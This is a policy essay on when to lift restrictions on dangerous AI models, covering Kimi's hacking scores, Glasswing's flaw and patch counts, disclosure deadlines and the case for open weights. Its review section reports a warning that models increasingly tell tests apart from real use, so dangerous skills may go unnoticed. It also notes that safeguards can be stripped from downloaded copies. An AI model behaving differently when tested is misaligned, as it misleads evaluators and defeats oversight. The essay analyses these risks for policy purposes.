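The Chinese company Moonshot tried to publish a strong general model without strong hacking skills. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A model that is good at reading and writing code can probably work out many attacks that it has never read about. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

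Kimi's score does not establish that it equals Mythos. That would require giving both models the same test, and Britain's AI Security Institute has a suitable one. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. If a downloadable model did the same, that would be good evidence that restricting Mythos Preview no longer keeps that level of skill from attackers.

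At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, though the lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter. Attackers need only a model good enough for their targets, so a restriction can lose much of its value before an open model fully catches up.

Data is usually scarcer than computing power for developers of biological AI tools. A restriction on a tool trained on public sequences may not last long after its developers publish their method, whereas a restriction on a tool built on unpublished laboratory results could last until someone repeats the experiments.

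### What the delay has bought

Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had an equivalent model. Help Net Security reports that its partners found 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. By October, Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. Partners and Anthropic had rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical in severity.

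The partners' count comes from a survey of a limited number of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ETV Bharat adds that there were 33 reports and that organisations classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. The project has about 200 members, so assuming that the others found as much as those who reported would give roughly that figure. The others may have found less, since organisations with impressive results have more reason to report them.

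The number of repairs is much less certain. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches so far, equal to about 7% of the number of flaws. The share of flaws fixed is probably higher. One patch can fix several flaws, and fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way.

Some large companies used the time well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks had put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies own their code, employ people to repair it and can send the fixes to customers.

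Open-source projects often depend on a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, and have done much less well. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports to them. In May, Techzine counted 75 repairs among the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 among 1,596 disclosed flaws. The November figures, from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), leave out duplicates, withdrawn findings and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone.

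| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, high and critical only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The security company VulnCheck judged the results more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard and calls the result a "staggering failure". But most of those findings are candidates that no maintainer has received, so maintainers could hardly have fixed them. Anthropic also updates the ledger only in occasional batches. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers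 only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly patch in their own products.

Even with those corrections, Anthropic has been reporting flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's own staff also fell behind, and by 8 October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

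Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan but leaves them to check the findings, though they were already overloaded. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. The curl results are hard to compare with that figure, because the scanner's findings reach maintainers without human review, whereas outside security firms had checked the sample behind an earlier version of Anthropic's figure.

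VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would be just as low if the restriction had worked perfectly and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could find them.

Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It began sending engineers to organisations that defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. In August it had announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Open-source projects already have thousands of reports they have not dealt with, so money for repairs is probably now worth more to them than a longer head start in finding flaws.

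### How early disclosure shortens a head start

Defenders can lose their head start on a particular flaw as soon as attackers learn roughly where to look. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web.

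Word of the flaws got out early. TechTarget described a widespread fear that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation.

Researchers found the PHP flaws using models that many people could use, so restricting one company's best model would not have kept the flaws secret. Once a rumour names the program, an attacker can skip most of the search, and a weaker model may be enough to find the flaw. The leak cut the website owners' head start from however long the researchers could have kept quiet to the few days before the first attacks.

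Anthropic has changed its disclosure rules for a similar reason. It now gives software makers 90 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the limit will be 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The old limit was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, which Anthropic no longer believes. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, will cut its limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

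The ledger offers some support for this change. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending.

Shorter deadlines push software makers to fix flaws sooner, but they also raise the risk that flaws become public before anyone has fixed them. Anthropic seems aware of this risk. It has given maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit, and it will negotiate longer periods for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

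### The case for open release

If a restriction delays attackers by only a few months while most defenders also lack access, there are good arguments that publishing the tool may be better.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can test it without its owner's permission. Researchers were able to show that further training could restore Evo 2's missing skill with human viruses because its weights were public. An owner that allowed only hosted use could have refused the experiment, and outsiders might have gone on believing that leaving out data on these viruses had made the model safe.

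Science also depends on repeating results. An owner can change or retire a hosted model, after which nobody can rerun an experiment that used it. A laboratory that keeps a copy of the weights can run the same version ten years later. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, adds that managed access makes it harder for developers to improve a tool or build on it. Much progress in biological AI has come from academic groups improving and extending existing tools.

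Open release reaches defenders that vetting programmes would miss. The maintainer of a small but widely used software package may not know that such a programme exists, and a hospital in a poor country may lack both the money and the paperwork to join. Both could use an open model as soon as someone showed them how.

An open model cannot be switched off from abroad. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 because of an order that most of them had no part in. A company running an open model on its own machines would have kept working, without having to send its clients' confidential data to anyone.

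Many developers of biological tools also think the danger is small and poorly defined. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a digital design harms nobody until someone makes the molecule, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. Rivera accepts this for current tools but expects later ones to produce designs that need much less testing. Rivera still judges managed access a poor fit for most tools available in 2025, because nobody had defined the threats precisely and few academic groups could afford to run it.

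Nobody can take back published weights, so a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken restriction. Rivera acknowledges that there is no effective way to monitor or control a model's use once it is open.

The strength of the argument against release depends on the harm a tool could cause. Software makers can patch a flaw after an open model reveals it, at some cost, and will eventually have fewer flaws left to find, but a pandemic has no comparable fix. The argument is therefore decisive for a tool that would substantially help someone cause a pandemic, and weak for the large majority of biological tools, which would not.

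Owners can provide some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights. They can let independent auditors inspect a model under contract, promise to keep old versions running for researchers, and pay for poorer laboratories' access. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models, which would spare academic developers the cost. Even with these measures, users would still depend partly on whoever runs the server.

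### A procedure for lifting a restriction

Anthropic has loosened its restrictions in steps. It started with the first Glasswing partners in April 2026, put Mythos 5 into a security product for business customers in August, and moved to the three-tier programme in October. The models stayed on servers throughout, so Anthropic could have reversed any of these steps.

Anthropic's stated condition for a general release was safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, but it did not specify in that announcement how strong they had to be. Without a measure, researchers who think a restriction has lasted too long and critics who think the company is loosening it too soon have no standard to cite.

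A better procedure would start on the day the restriction does:

1. The owner writes down the harm it fears, the test that showed the tool could contribute to that harm, and the results that would justify lifting the restriction.
2. It sets a date for the first review. A leak of the weights, the release of a comparable open model or a serious misuse brings the review forward.
3. Reviewers who do not work for the owner examine the evidence and publish their decision, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
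4. The owner loosens hosted access first and watches what happens. It considers releasing the weights only after that.

The results in the first step could take several forms, each of which has a weakness.

| Reason to lift | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can already get an equal tool | A downloadable model passes the same test at a similar cost | The least careful developer decides for everyone |
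| Defenders have had time to prepare | Users have installed fixes for most known serious flaws in the most widely used software | New software brings new flaws, so the work never quite ends |
| Safeguards work | Outside testers fail to get past them after an agreed amount of effort | Someone may find a new method, and users can strip safeguards from a downloaded copy |
| The restriction does more harm than good | Records of refused applicants, delayed research and blocked legitimate requests | Nobody can count the attacks that did not happen |

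Reviewers should also trust a reassuring test of the model itself less than a worrying one, especially before its weights are released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous skill may go unnoticed.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Fixed review dates make early action less risky, because a mistaken restriction does not have to last. The right interval between reviews depends on how fast rivals are catching up. If a company expects others to match its hacking model in six to 12 months, a yearly review could come after the restriction has stopped being useful, so a review every three months would be more sensible. A yearly review may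 be enough for a biological tool built on data that would take years to reproduce.

Restrictions on hosted use should lapse unless the reviewers agree to renew them, since the owner can restore them later, but a decision to withhold weights should stand unless the reviewers agree to reverse it. Governments need expiry dates at least as much as companies do. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the US regulations for about 18 months after officials announced that they would not enforce it, and an expiry date could have removed it without further action.

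The choice of reviewers matters because everyone involved has incentives that could bias the decision. A company may lift a restriction early to sell more, or keep it because exclusive access is worth more to its favoured customers. Officials may keep a restriction too long because they would be blamed for an attack, but probably not for a treatment that arrived two years late. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. The same body could decide when restrictions end. It should include software maintainers and researchers from outside the favoured institutions, and let anyone propose a change, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines.

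These criteria conflict when applied to Mythos at the end of 2026. Open-source maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them, which is a reason to keep the filters on the public version. But Kimi's progress suggests that the filters may not keep similar skills from attackers for much longer. Anthropic could use the remaining time to pay for repairs and admit more defenders, and the AI Security Institute could run its two simulations on the best downloadable model every three months. Once a downloadable model completes both, Anthropic should relax the filters that block skills at that level, because they would mainly hinder people who obey the rules.
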